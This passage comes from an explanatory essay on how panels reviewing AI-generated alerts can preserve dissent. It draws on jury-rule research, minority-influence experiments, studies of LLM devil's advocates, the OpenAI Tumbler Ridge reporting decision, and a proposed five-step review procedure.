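| Six, unanimity, jurors vote as they see it | 0.1% | 88% |
| Six, unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 19% | 48% |
| Six, at least four votes | 7% | 26% |

When jurors vote strategically under unanimity, a jury of six convicts more innocent people than a jury of three. Unanimity is also worse for the innocent than majority rule when there are six jurors, though it is still better when there are three. That objection to unanimity therefore doesn't apply to a small panel with these figures, and a strict standard of proof weakens it further. Jurors who wanted to be 90% sure of guilt would have no reason to vote against their own impression of innocence, because two impressions of guilt and one of innocence leave only a 70% chance of guilt.

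Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction with groups of three and six. Each participant privately saw a coloured ball drawn from one of two jars, and the group voted on which jar it was. Under unanimity, many people voted for the jar that stood for guilt even though their ball suggested the other one, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups made fewer wrongful "convictions" under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory. People don't vote as consistently as the model assumes, and under unanimity a single stray vote for innocence prevents a conviction.

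Peter Coughlan (2000) replied that real juries differ from the model in two ways. Jurors talk before they vote, and if they all want the same thing, they have every reason to share their views honestly and then vote on the pooled evidence. They may also fail to reach a verdict. When acquittal also requires unanimity, one juror's vote matters whether all the others favour conviction or all favour acquittal, so that juror has less reason to assume that everyone else thinks the defendant is guilty.

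The strategic argument also affects the rule that any one member can escalate. Carla's vote to escalate changes the outcome only if Ana and Ben have both voted to dismiss. If all three judged the file independently at the error rates above, an alert that Ana and Ben call false and Carla calls real has only about a 4% chance of being real. If the panel's standard is to escalate when that chance is at least 10%, Carla has a defensible reason to vote to dismiss, and so does each of her colleagues in the same position. The rule would then catch fewer real cases than the table shows. This reasoning fails if Carla knows something the others don't, since their votes to dismiss don't take it into account.

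### The account OpenAI flagged in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but said the activity had not met its test for reporting, a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others. Eight months later, police identified the user as the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

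The people who took the system's alert most seriously lost the argument, and nobody moved towards agreeing with the machine. The result is closer to that of the evenly split juries, because supporters of a referral had to show that the risk was both credible and imminent, while opponents needed only a doubt about one of the two. But no public account describes how the dozen employees divided or whether they voted, so it isn't clear that they were close to evenly split.

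With a two-part test, the outcome can also depend on how the group counts opinions. Suppose one of three reviewers thinks a threat is both credible and imminent, another thinks it is only credible, and the third thinks it is only imminent. If they vote on each part separately, both parts pass two to one and the case goes to the police. If they vote directly on whether to call the police, the proposal fails two to one. Devine and colleagues describe a mock-jury experiment by Tatsuya Kameda that found a similar effect. In a civil case with two legal criteria, how juries worked through the criteria affected how often they found the defendant liable, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the law required both criteria or just one.

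**Who made the decision is in dispute.** The Journal attributes it to OpenAI's leaders, but Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), summarising the Journal's reporting, says the staff group itself decided against a referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and that people present at the shooting filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

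One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiff alleges this "on information and belief", which means believing it without claiming to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, and denied that public relations had played any part. British Columbia has since sued as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the claims as negligence and the design of an unsafe product.

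These versions imply different remedies. If the employees talked one another out of a referral, a rule letting any one of them escalate might have changed the outcome. If they recommended a referral and someone above them refused, a voting rule for the group would have made no difference unless it also let the group contact the police without approval.

OpenAI's default was also less effective than it may have appeared. Banning the account gave the group an option between doing nothing and calling the police, but the user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. In April 2026, Altman apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. Around the same time, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. Its published policy was to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

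### Judging the decision without hindsight

Knowing what happened makes the warning signs look clearer than they were in June 2025. The relevant comparison is with the other accounts that looked equally alarming at the time, but there is no public count of how many turned out to be harmless.

An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 such accounts, and ten of the users would go on to commit serious violence. If panels of three make errors at the same rates as before, the voting rules give these results:

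| Who must agree to call the police | Dangerous users reported (of 10) | Harmless users reported (of 9,990) | Harmless users per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members | 5 | 270 | 53 |
| Any two of the three | 9 | 2,158 | 241 |
| Any one of the three | 10 | 6,563 | 662 |

Even if the panel had to be unanimous, police would be sent to dozens of harmless people for each dangerous one. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. That distress is a serious consideration when so many of the visits would be unnecessary. If one in 20 of the accounts were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, a unanimity rule would lead to about one report of a harmless person for each report of a dangerous one, and the decision not to call would be much harder to defend.

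A referral also helps only if the police can do something useful with it. The Journal reports that local police already knew the Tumbler Ridge suspect, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's information might have prompted them to do more, or it might have added little to what they knew. The earlier test for recalling a woman after a mammogram therefore needs one more term, *r*, the chance that a referral would prevent the attack. With *p* now the chance that a user is dangerous, *b* the benefit of preventing an attack and *h* the harm of reporting a harmless person, a referral is worthwhile if

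*prb* > (1 − *p*)*h*.

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *r* is one in ten, preventing an attack has to be worth about 10,000 unnecessary reports. Many people would accept that number to save several lives, but others could reasonably disagree.

How soon the attack might come matters in this formula only through its effect on *r*. The shooting took place eight months after the alert, so OpenAI's leaders may have been right in June 2025 that the risk was not imminent. If so, they applied the company's test correctly, and the test ruled out a referral that might have been worth making.

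## What makes a dissenter persuasive

A dissenter can help a panel by winning colleagues over to the dissenter's answer or by making them examine the case again. Another look can improve the decision even if the dissenter is wrong. For example, a nurse may wrongly blame a patient's fast heart rate on pain, but a doctor who opens the chart to answer her may notice a new drug that explains it.

### Consistent minorities

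In psychology, minority influence is the effect of a few dissenters on a larger group. The best-known experiment, *Influence of a Consistent Minority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969), reversed Asch's arrangement by putting the accomplices in the minority. Four real participants and two accomplices named the colours of 36 blue slides. In some groups the accomplices called every slide green. In others they called 24 green and 12 blue.

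Participants called the slides green 8.42% of the time (about three slides out of 36) when the accomplices were consistent, and 1.25% of the time (fewer than one slide) when they were not. According to the study notes *Moscovici et al 1969*, 32% of participants yielded to the consistent minority. Asch's majorities drew wrong answers more than four times as often as the consistent accomplices did, although the tasks differed.

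Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists four qualities that Moscovici thought made a minority persuasive: consistency (which he considered the most important), confidence, apparent objectivity and resistance to pressure.

The accomplices were wrong about every slide they called green, so consistency can help a mistaken dissenter as well as a correct one. They also had each other's support, which a lone doubter on a panel of three lacks. The closest equivalent to calling every slide green would be disputing every alert, and colleagues would have good reason to discount a reviewer who did that, because they can learn nothing about a particular case from a verdict that never varies. A reviewer who disputes only some alerts, and can explain why, isn't inconsistent in the way the accomplices were. For a panel, the more relevant kind of consistency is keeping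 to one objection throughout a discussion, which the experiment did not test.

### Public votes and private opinions

Moscovici believed minorities and majorities influence people in different ways. When people disagree with a majority, they compare themselves with its members and may go along without being convinced. People who face a dissenting minority look harder at the evidence to find out why it disagrees, so their private opinions may change more than their public answers.

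Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) looked for such private changes with another colour experiment. Participants named the colour of a slide, then the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen once the slide was gone. Blue and green slides leave different afterimages, and few people know which colours to expect, so a shift in the afterimage might reveal a change that participants were unaware of. As predicted, the afterimages shifted when the accomplice represented a minority, and shifted more after the accomplice left. They found the same result when they repeated the experiment, but it is a surprising basis for a theory.

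Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed a simpler account in which majority and minority influence follow the same rule. Influence depends on the product of a group's strength (such as its members' status), its immediacy (how close they are) and its size. On this account, a lone dissenter has less influence only because they are one person, and expertise or seniority can partly make up for that.

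The broadest evidence comes from a 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments by Wendy Wood and colleagues, summarised in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996). People who heard a minority's view moved towards it by a small to moderate amount compared with people who heard no message. Majorities had more influence than minorities when researchers asked directly about the issue, whether people answered publicly or privately. But the difference disappeared on indirect measures, where people were less aware that their answers were related to the message. For example, someone might hear a minority argue that companies are mainly responsible for pollution, and later become less willing to blame individuals for it.

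These results only partly fit Moscovici's theory. Minorities did have a hidden influence, but privacy alone wasn't enough to reveal it. Wood and colleagues infer that people don't want to side with a deviant minority even in their own minds. Panel members vote directly on the case, so a minority can expect to have the least influence there. A secret ballot would protect members from their colleagues' disapproval but might not remove this reluctance.

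People were reluctant to agree directly with members of unusual social groups, but much less reluctant to agree with a minority defined only by its size, such as "18% of the population". In one of the 1996 experiments, participants moved away from their own opinion after learning that a group they disliked shared it. A panel member whom colleagues see as hostile to the technology could therefore harm a good argument by making it. Colleagues have less reason to resist a member who is simply outvoted on one occasion.

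Wood and colleagues also describe how a majority can change the way people interpret a question. Allen and Wilder (1980) told participants that everyone in a group had said they would never go out of their way to help someone if it meant giving up a pleasure. Participants decided that "go out of my way" must mean risking one's life, which made the group's answer reasonable. When one other person disagreed with the group, participants kept the ordinary meaning of being inconvenienced. A majority could similarly change how reviewers interpret "imminent" in a policy on reporting threats. An ally may help a dissenter keep the original meaning in mind, as well as find the courage to disagree.

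### When disagreement helps without a correct member

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that dissenting minorities are useful even when they fail to persuade. She holds that people who encounter a minority view consider more options, including ones that neither they nor the minority proposed. In experiments by Nemeth and others, exposure to dissent led individuals to produce more and better solutions to problems. But many of those individuals only read about the dissenting opinion or heard of it from an experimenter, which is easier to take calmly than an argument in person.

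Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues studied real discussions in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. In most groups the facts formed a hidden profile, meaning that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each knew alone. Before forming the groups, the researchers asked each person which candidate they preferred, and they used the answers to create groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

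| Before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. The 26% is no better than picking a name at random, but groups that began in agreement did far worse. One of those groups exchanged preferences, found that they matched and decided without mentioning any facts. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The longer and fuller discussions explained most of the benefit. It made no difference whether the group had split two against one or all three members preferred different candidates.

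Groups with only one correct member also did much better than chance. They were right 62% of the time, whereas they would have been right 33% of the time if each had adopted the view of a randomly chosen member.

The gap between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to prefer the best candidate, so those who did may have been more perceptive or persuasive than the rest. In an earlier experiment, led by Brodbeck, groups split two against one chose the best candidate only 5% of the time. All the groups in the later experiment knew that one candidate was clearly best and had to agree unanimously. They could also talk for 45 minutes before anyone hurried them, which is more time than most panels reviewing an alert have.

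Many panels also choose between only two answers. If the alert is false and two members think it is real, a third who disagrees must be right, so a dissenter cannot help by being wrong in a different way. The 62% is then the more relevant figure. Mistaken dissent is more likely to help when the panel asks an open question, such as what is making the patient's heart race. One member may say sepsis and another bleeding, and while arguing they may think of a drug reaction that neither had considered.

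### Authentic dissent and the devil's advocate

An organisation can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers, but it can't order authentic dissent, which comes from someone who believes the objection.

Nemeth tested whether a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate have different effects when they make the same arguments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some conditions, the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case,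 those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly listed further support for the view they already held.

Because the arguments were identical, weak advocacy can't explain this result. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whom participants knew to agree with the assigned position, one whom they knew to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion they didn't know. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the advocates, including the one who believed the assigned argument.

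In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. There is a point in answering a sincere opponent, who might change their mind. People can dismiss a devil's advocate as someone who is only doing a job.

Older research is more favorable to devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, by Schwenk (1990) and Katzenstein (1996), to support the view that devil's advocates and similar methods improve group decisions. They add that the methods impose a structure on the discussion, which may account for some of the benefit. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a counterplan.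 Among 25 groups given a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

The two bodies of research mostly address different questions. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters and counted thoughts or solutions. Many of the older studies compared groups using a formal method with groups using none and judged their decisions. A devil's advocate could easily be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent. The role may also be unpleasant, since people who play it can worry about whether the group will still accept them.

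### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model can dissent without risking its standing in the group. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the COMPAS experiment, tested whether a language model could help groups use a machine's predictions better. The 350 participants again predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They started in 120 groups of three, some of which later lost a member.

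This time the researchers built their own risk model, RiskComp. They deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of its training data so that it would predict poorly for them. In the group task, RiskComp was correct for 37.5% of the defendants of this kind and 62.5% of the others. Participants had practised only on the kinds of defendant included in the training data, where RiskComp was correct in six cases out of eight, so they had no warning of the weakness.

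For each of eight defendants, members recorded a private prediction, saw RiskComp's, discussed the case and made a final prediction. The majority decided the group's answer. In 24 groups, people discussed the cases by themselves. The others also had a devil's advocate that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in one of four versions:

| | Argued against RiskComp | Argued against the group's initial majority |
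|---|---|---|
| Spoke only at the start | 28 groups | 23 groups |
| Replied during the discussion | 28 groups | 17 groups |

The first kind opened with three objections of fewer than 20 words each, such as "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The interactive kind checked each new chat message and questioned any reason given for agreeing with the side the advocate was meant to oppose.

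Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). A yes-or-no result has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the gain was no more than about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight. The evidence for this gain is also weak. If none of the four advocates had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be roughly one in six, or slightly less because all four comparisons used the same control groups.

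None of the advocates significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions, which was their purpose. The interactive ones seemed to reduce it, but not reliably. The successful version also helped mainly with the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, rather than kinds missing from its training data. The language model was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about RiskComp's training data, so it could not identify for the group which predictions to distrust. Oddly, the advocate that opened with objections to RiskComp may have made groups slightly more willing to accept RiskComp's correct predictions (p = 0.062).

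An advocate that argued against the majority made no clear difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments weren't convincing enough, or that the challenge made people less confident and less willing to talk. When the advocate was interactive, groups had shorter discussions with it if it argued against the majority than if it argued against RiskComp.

People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, averaging 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those whose advocate raised objections to RiskComp only at the start. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without an advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). Constant argument may have made the discussion feel unsuccessful even while it was helping. An organisation that chose among these methods by asking staff how well their meetings went could easily reject the most accurate one.

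Participants usually answered the advocate, and some said that it raised interesting points. Others lost patience when it repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the file. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Another complained that there was no need to rethink the case of a defendant with 19 earlier crimes. The advocate's replies also sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on.

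GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a newer model might repeat itself less and argue better. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to challenge design students who were improving a city's website for reporting potholes and similar problems. The agent raised objections on behalf of residents, city staff and others, and students could mark each objection as useful or not before the agent produced more.

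The 45 students worked alone in three conditions. Students who used the agent and students who read written instructions for thinking through the same kinds of conflict both reconsidered their designs more and made more improvements than those who simply reflected on their work. Students who used the agent also produced more new ideas and discarded more old ones than those who read the instructions. This is encouraging evidence that newer models can provoke thought, but the task had no right answer and involved no group, so it can't show whether they would help a panel reject a false alert.

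### Supporting a junior who disagrees

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which the dissenter also had the least power. They assigned 96 people in South Korea to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The researchers said the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, but they paid everyone the same.

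Each group chose a new team leader and a contractor by text chat, making one of these decisions without AI. For the other, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, joined the chat and posted a comment after every eight messages. In half the groups, it raised its own counterarguments, mostly as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

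| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI raised its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the AI express juniors' opinions was meant to protect them, but it made them feel less safe. Several had expected their opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, then saw the seniors disregard it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn. They typed more in this condition, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

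Nemeth's findings suggest why relaying the junior's objection through the machine failed. The junior sincerely disagreed, but the seniors saw only a machine whose role was to object. Hiding the junior's identity also kept them from knowing that anyone believed the objection. If they had known the machine could relay a member's views, they might have taken the objection more seriously, but with only one junior in the group, they could also have guessed whose it was.

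The AI's own counterarguments were better for juniors' morale. One participant felt less conspicuous because the AI disagreed too, and another said its arguments made the atmosphere more fluid. But juniors felt no safer than without AI, and the groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time across the experiment. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI. Neither decision had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved the groups' judgement.

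### Objections that cost nobody anything

*Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026), a position paper about teams that analyse interviews, argues that software should routinely raise disagreement. Challenging a colleague is risky, especially for junior staff, but if the software always does it, "no individual team member has to bear the social cost of being the dissenter". The same argument applies to a panel reviewing alerts. The machine has already proposed an answer, and an automatic objection would ensure that it was challenged.

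An advocate that objects every time gives people no information about the case, and neither does a reviewer who always agrees with the machine. If a system's recommendations are right 90 times in 100, an advocate that disputes all of them will be wrong 90 times, and people will reasonably stop listening before it catches an error. If most alerts are false, as with the 585 in the opening example, the same advocate will usually be right, but it still won't help anyone find the 90 real ones.

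A more selective advocate would deserve more attention. Suppose it had its own evidence, and disputed 60% of the wrong recommendations but only 10% of the correct ones. In 100 cases with ten wrong recommendations, it would raise 15 objections, six of them justified. An objection would then mean a 40% chance of error instead of 10%, but the advocate would miss four of the ten errors. Chiang and colleagues' advocate had no such evidence, so it could only prompt people to think harder about every case.

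Prompting may still be worthwhile if people respond to it. Groups in Chiang and colleagues' study wrote longer discussions when they had the interactive advocate, and one version of it may have made them more accurate. But within eight cases, participants were already learning to ignore repeated objections, and staff who review alerts every day would have far more time to learn the same habit. People may ignore the advocate partly because it doesn't risk disapproval by objecting. A colleague who takes that risk shows that they mean what they say.

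The advocate also had a social downside, since the groups that argued with it most thought less of their teammates' contributions. That might be worth accepting if the advocate made it easier for a person with a real doubt to speak, but Lee and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence of this so far. Juniors felt less marginalised when the AI raised its own counterarguments, but they sent about as many messages as they did without it and typed no more.

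## How to organise a panel so that dissent survives

The five-step procedure below is meant to keep doubts that staff already have from going unheard in a meeting. An organisation can do that, but it can't order staff to disagree sincerely. No study has tested all five steps together on panels that review AI alerts. In the table, "direct" evidence comes from people working with a machine, and "borrowed" evidence comes from groups working without one.

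| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Members privately record a verdict and their reasons | The machine or a colleague shapes their first opinion | Direct but mixed; also borrowed | Reading time, less use of correct advice |
| 2. The software shows its output, and members privately record a second verdict | Members count the same evidence twice, and nobody can tell what the machine changed | Almost none | A minute or so |
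| 3. Each member states facts the others may lack | Private facts never reach the group | Borrowed and weak | Meeting time |
| 4. Members discuss the case, with the senior member speaking last | Juniors defer | Borrowed and indirect | The group hears its most experienced opinion late |
| 5. Members vote on the record, and anyone outvoted can escalate | The objection disappears with the vote | Some for recording individual verdicts, none for escalation | Extra reviews |

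The sepsis alert on the hospital ward described earlier can illustrate these steps. Two in three of these alerts are real, and the panel confirms any alert that is more likely real than false. The doctor knows about the patient's lung disease, the pharmacist knows about the steroid, and each puts the chance of sepsis at 55%. This time the nurse has stronger evidence, because the patient's heart rate returned to normal after ten minutes' rest. If such a return to normal is only a third as common in sepsis as in false alerts, the nurse should put the chance at 40%. Someone who knew all three facts would put it at 19%. The nurse is right to doubt the alert, but the doctor and the pharmacist both start out in favour of confirming it.

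### Judging before seeing the machine's output

Each member first reads the file alone. The nurse writes "40%, false, heart rate normal after rest", while the doctor and the pharmacist each write "55%, real" and give their own reasons. They know an alert prompted the review, but the software hides the score and the readings it was based on. To hide the alert as well, the hospital would have to mix in files from patients who had not triggered one. That would mean more reading, though it might also reveal cases the machine missed.

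In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether radiologists should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded a diagnosis first, and eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. When the AI flagged an abnormality, those who saw its output at once reported the abnormality 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

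On the abnormalities that experts were least likely to dispute, radiologists who judged first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% against 91%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not noticeably slow them down, although individuals varied too much for a precise comparison.

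The radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's output, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. So giving a private verdict first may protect the nurse's doubt but also make the doctor less willing to listen to it.

Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay people. One found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and the third found no difference. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports the opposite result. Five specialists who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI agent ended up agreeing with it more than six physicians who used it while they worked, and the six were no less accurate. With so few doctors,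 and trainees in only one of the groups, differences between the individual doctors could explain this.

### What Delphi and nominal groups add

Two older methods for human groups also start with private judgements. In the nominal group technique, members write down estimates, discuss them and then privately write down final estimates, which an organiser combines. In the Delphi method, members never meet. A facilitator collects anonymous estimates and comments, sends everyone a summary and asks for revised estimates, sometimes over several rounds.

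*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Rowe and Wright, found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, tied with them in two, and did worse in one. It found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) found smaller differences. Student groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.62 points for Delphi, 5.92 for nominal groups and 7.21 for ordinary meetings, but the differences were not statistically significant. The setup may have favoured ordinary meetings, because the groups had no hierarchy and nobody was likely to have special knowledge. Participants rated nominal groups highest on nearly every measure.

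Delphi's extra rounds also take time and, according to *Forecasting* (2020), may lead more people to drop out. A nominal group can finish in one meeting, so it suits an urgent alert better.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is the closest match to the first steps of the procedure. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used it with five groups of five people, who judged whether 25 published findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Members privately gave probabilities and reasons, saw one another's answers without names, discussed them face to face and then privately gave probabilities again. Discussion made 254 judgements more accurate and 121 less accurate, and left 250 unchanged.

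Each finding took about 15 minutes of private work and 15 minutes of discussion. At that pace, a panel of three would spend 90 minutes of staff time on each alert. A company reviewing a flagged account might accept that, but a hospital ward would need a much shorter process.

Members of such groups don't seem to give in too easily. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, participants changed their best estimates on only three of 13 questions on average. Accuracy improved on two-thirds of the questions where they made changes.

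### Revealing the score, then sharing facts

Once all three members have submitted their verdicts, the software shows the score and the readings that produced it. Each member then records a second private verdict. The score reflects the same heart rate, breathing and white-cell count that the pharmacist has already considered, but a high score may still tempt the pharmacist to go from 55% to 70%. Treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses how it can make people with AI assistance less accurate. Listing the readings beside the score might make the overlap easier to notice, though that is a guess.

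Next, each member states any fact the others may not know, without giving a verdict. The group now hears about the normal heart rate, the lung disease and the steroid, and anyone who weighs all three correctly will reject the alert.

The reasoning for this step is stronger than the evidence. In the experiment on choosing a host city, a language model got groups to share more facts but did not improve their choices. Timing may matter, since members may already have settled on an answer by the time these facts came up. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes studies by Gürkan and Yan in which a chatbot gave teams extra information and improved their decisions most when it did so early in the discussion.

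### Discussion and the final vote

The doctor has the most authority on this panel, so the nurse and the pharmacist give their opinions first. The doctor has already shared the fact about lung disease, so the group loses no information by waiting for the doctor's opinion. But it may lose time if the doctor could have settled a question at once.

The evidence for having senior members speak last is indirect. According to *BARD* (2020), the Delphi method hides members' identities partly to reduce the influence of apparent seniority. That suggests seniority can sway a group, but it doesn't show that speaking last solves the problem. The mock jurors who switched after hearing three votes in a row show that order can matter, but none of them outranked the others.

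Discussion carries a further risk when a group must answer yes or no. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, asked groups of 20 people factual questions, showed them how the others had voted and let them vote again. In 26 groups the majority was wrong at first. The vote changed in 21 of these, and in 17 of those 21 the wrong majority grew. People in a majority have little reason to switch, so most of those who do switch are joining it.

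Exchanging numbers instead of votes doesn't reliably solve this. In an earlier experiment that Becker, Guilbeault and Smith reanalysed, one group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After members saw one another's estimates, the group's average improved from 435 to 466, but the share who wrongly put the meal below 600 calories rose from 74% to 84%.

They conclude that groups that must vote should keep their judgements independent. On the ward, independent voting would confirm a false alert by two votes to one, because the nurse's colleagues would never learn about the heart rate. A reasonable compromise is to discuss the case when the written reasons include facts that other members lacked, and otherwise to count the private verdicts.

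Each member then signs a final verdict. Suppose the doctor still thinks the patient has sepsis, but the pharmacist now agrees with the nurse that the patient does not. The panel dismisses the alert by two votes to one, and the doctor can ask for another blood test. If the pharmacist had sided with the doctor, the nurse could have sent the case to a clinician outside the panel, who would see the file and everyone's reasons but not the vote.

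The experiments on monitoring automation give some support for recording individual verdicts, because people in them worked harder when they expected individual feedback. Nobody has shown that a right to escalate improves panels' decisions about alerts, and it could create a lot of work for the outside clinician. In the earlier example, three reviewers initially disagreed on about 355 of the 585 alerts. If none of them changed their minds and every outvoted reviewer escalated, the clinician would have to review all of those alerts.

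### Replacing discussion with a rule

A panel can also avoid the pressures of discussion by combining separate verdicts according to a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* describes one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, which brings in a second person to break the tie only when the first disagrees with the AI. The rule was tested on existing judgements on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

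The rule did better than advice because people often ignored good advice. They adopted only 34% of correct AI verdicts that contradicted their own, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the AI's verdict sided with the AI 71% of the time. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the rule would beat advice only where the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

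*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the same rule with a majority vote of three people. If every person and the AI are independently right 80% of the time, both methods are right in 89.6% of cases. But the rule needs a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens 32% of the time, so it uses an average of 1.32 people per case, compared with 2.32 for a vote that stops once two people agree. Across six datasets, the rule was up to ten percentage points more accurate than the vote and cost 28% to 44% less. Its advantage shrinks if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

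The researchers got these results by recombining verdicts that people had already given. Second reviewers might judge differently if they knew that a colleague and the machine had disagreed. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) also reports an advantage in combining human and AI diagnoses.

A lone doubter doesn't have to persuade anyone under this rule, because disagreeing with the machine automatically brings in another person. But the reviewers don't share facts, so on the ward the nurse would reject the alert and the doctor, still at 55%, would wrongly confirm it. If the doctor saw the nurse's note about the heart rate, but not the nurse's verdict, the doctor's estimate should fall to 29%. Sharing reasons makes the second judgement less independent, but in this case it would lead the doctor to the correct decision.

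### How a panel can measure its own drift

The procedure leaves three sets of verdicts for each alert. When the panel later learns which alerts were false, it can compare them. Here are some invented results for 100 false alerts:

| | Share of false alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| Members' average before seeing the score | 30% |
| Members' average after seeing the score, before discussion | 40% |
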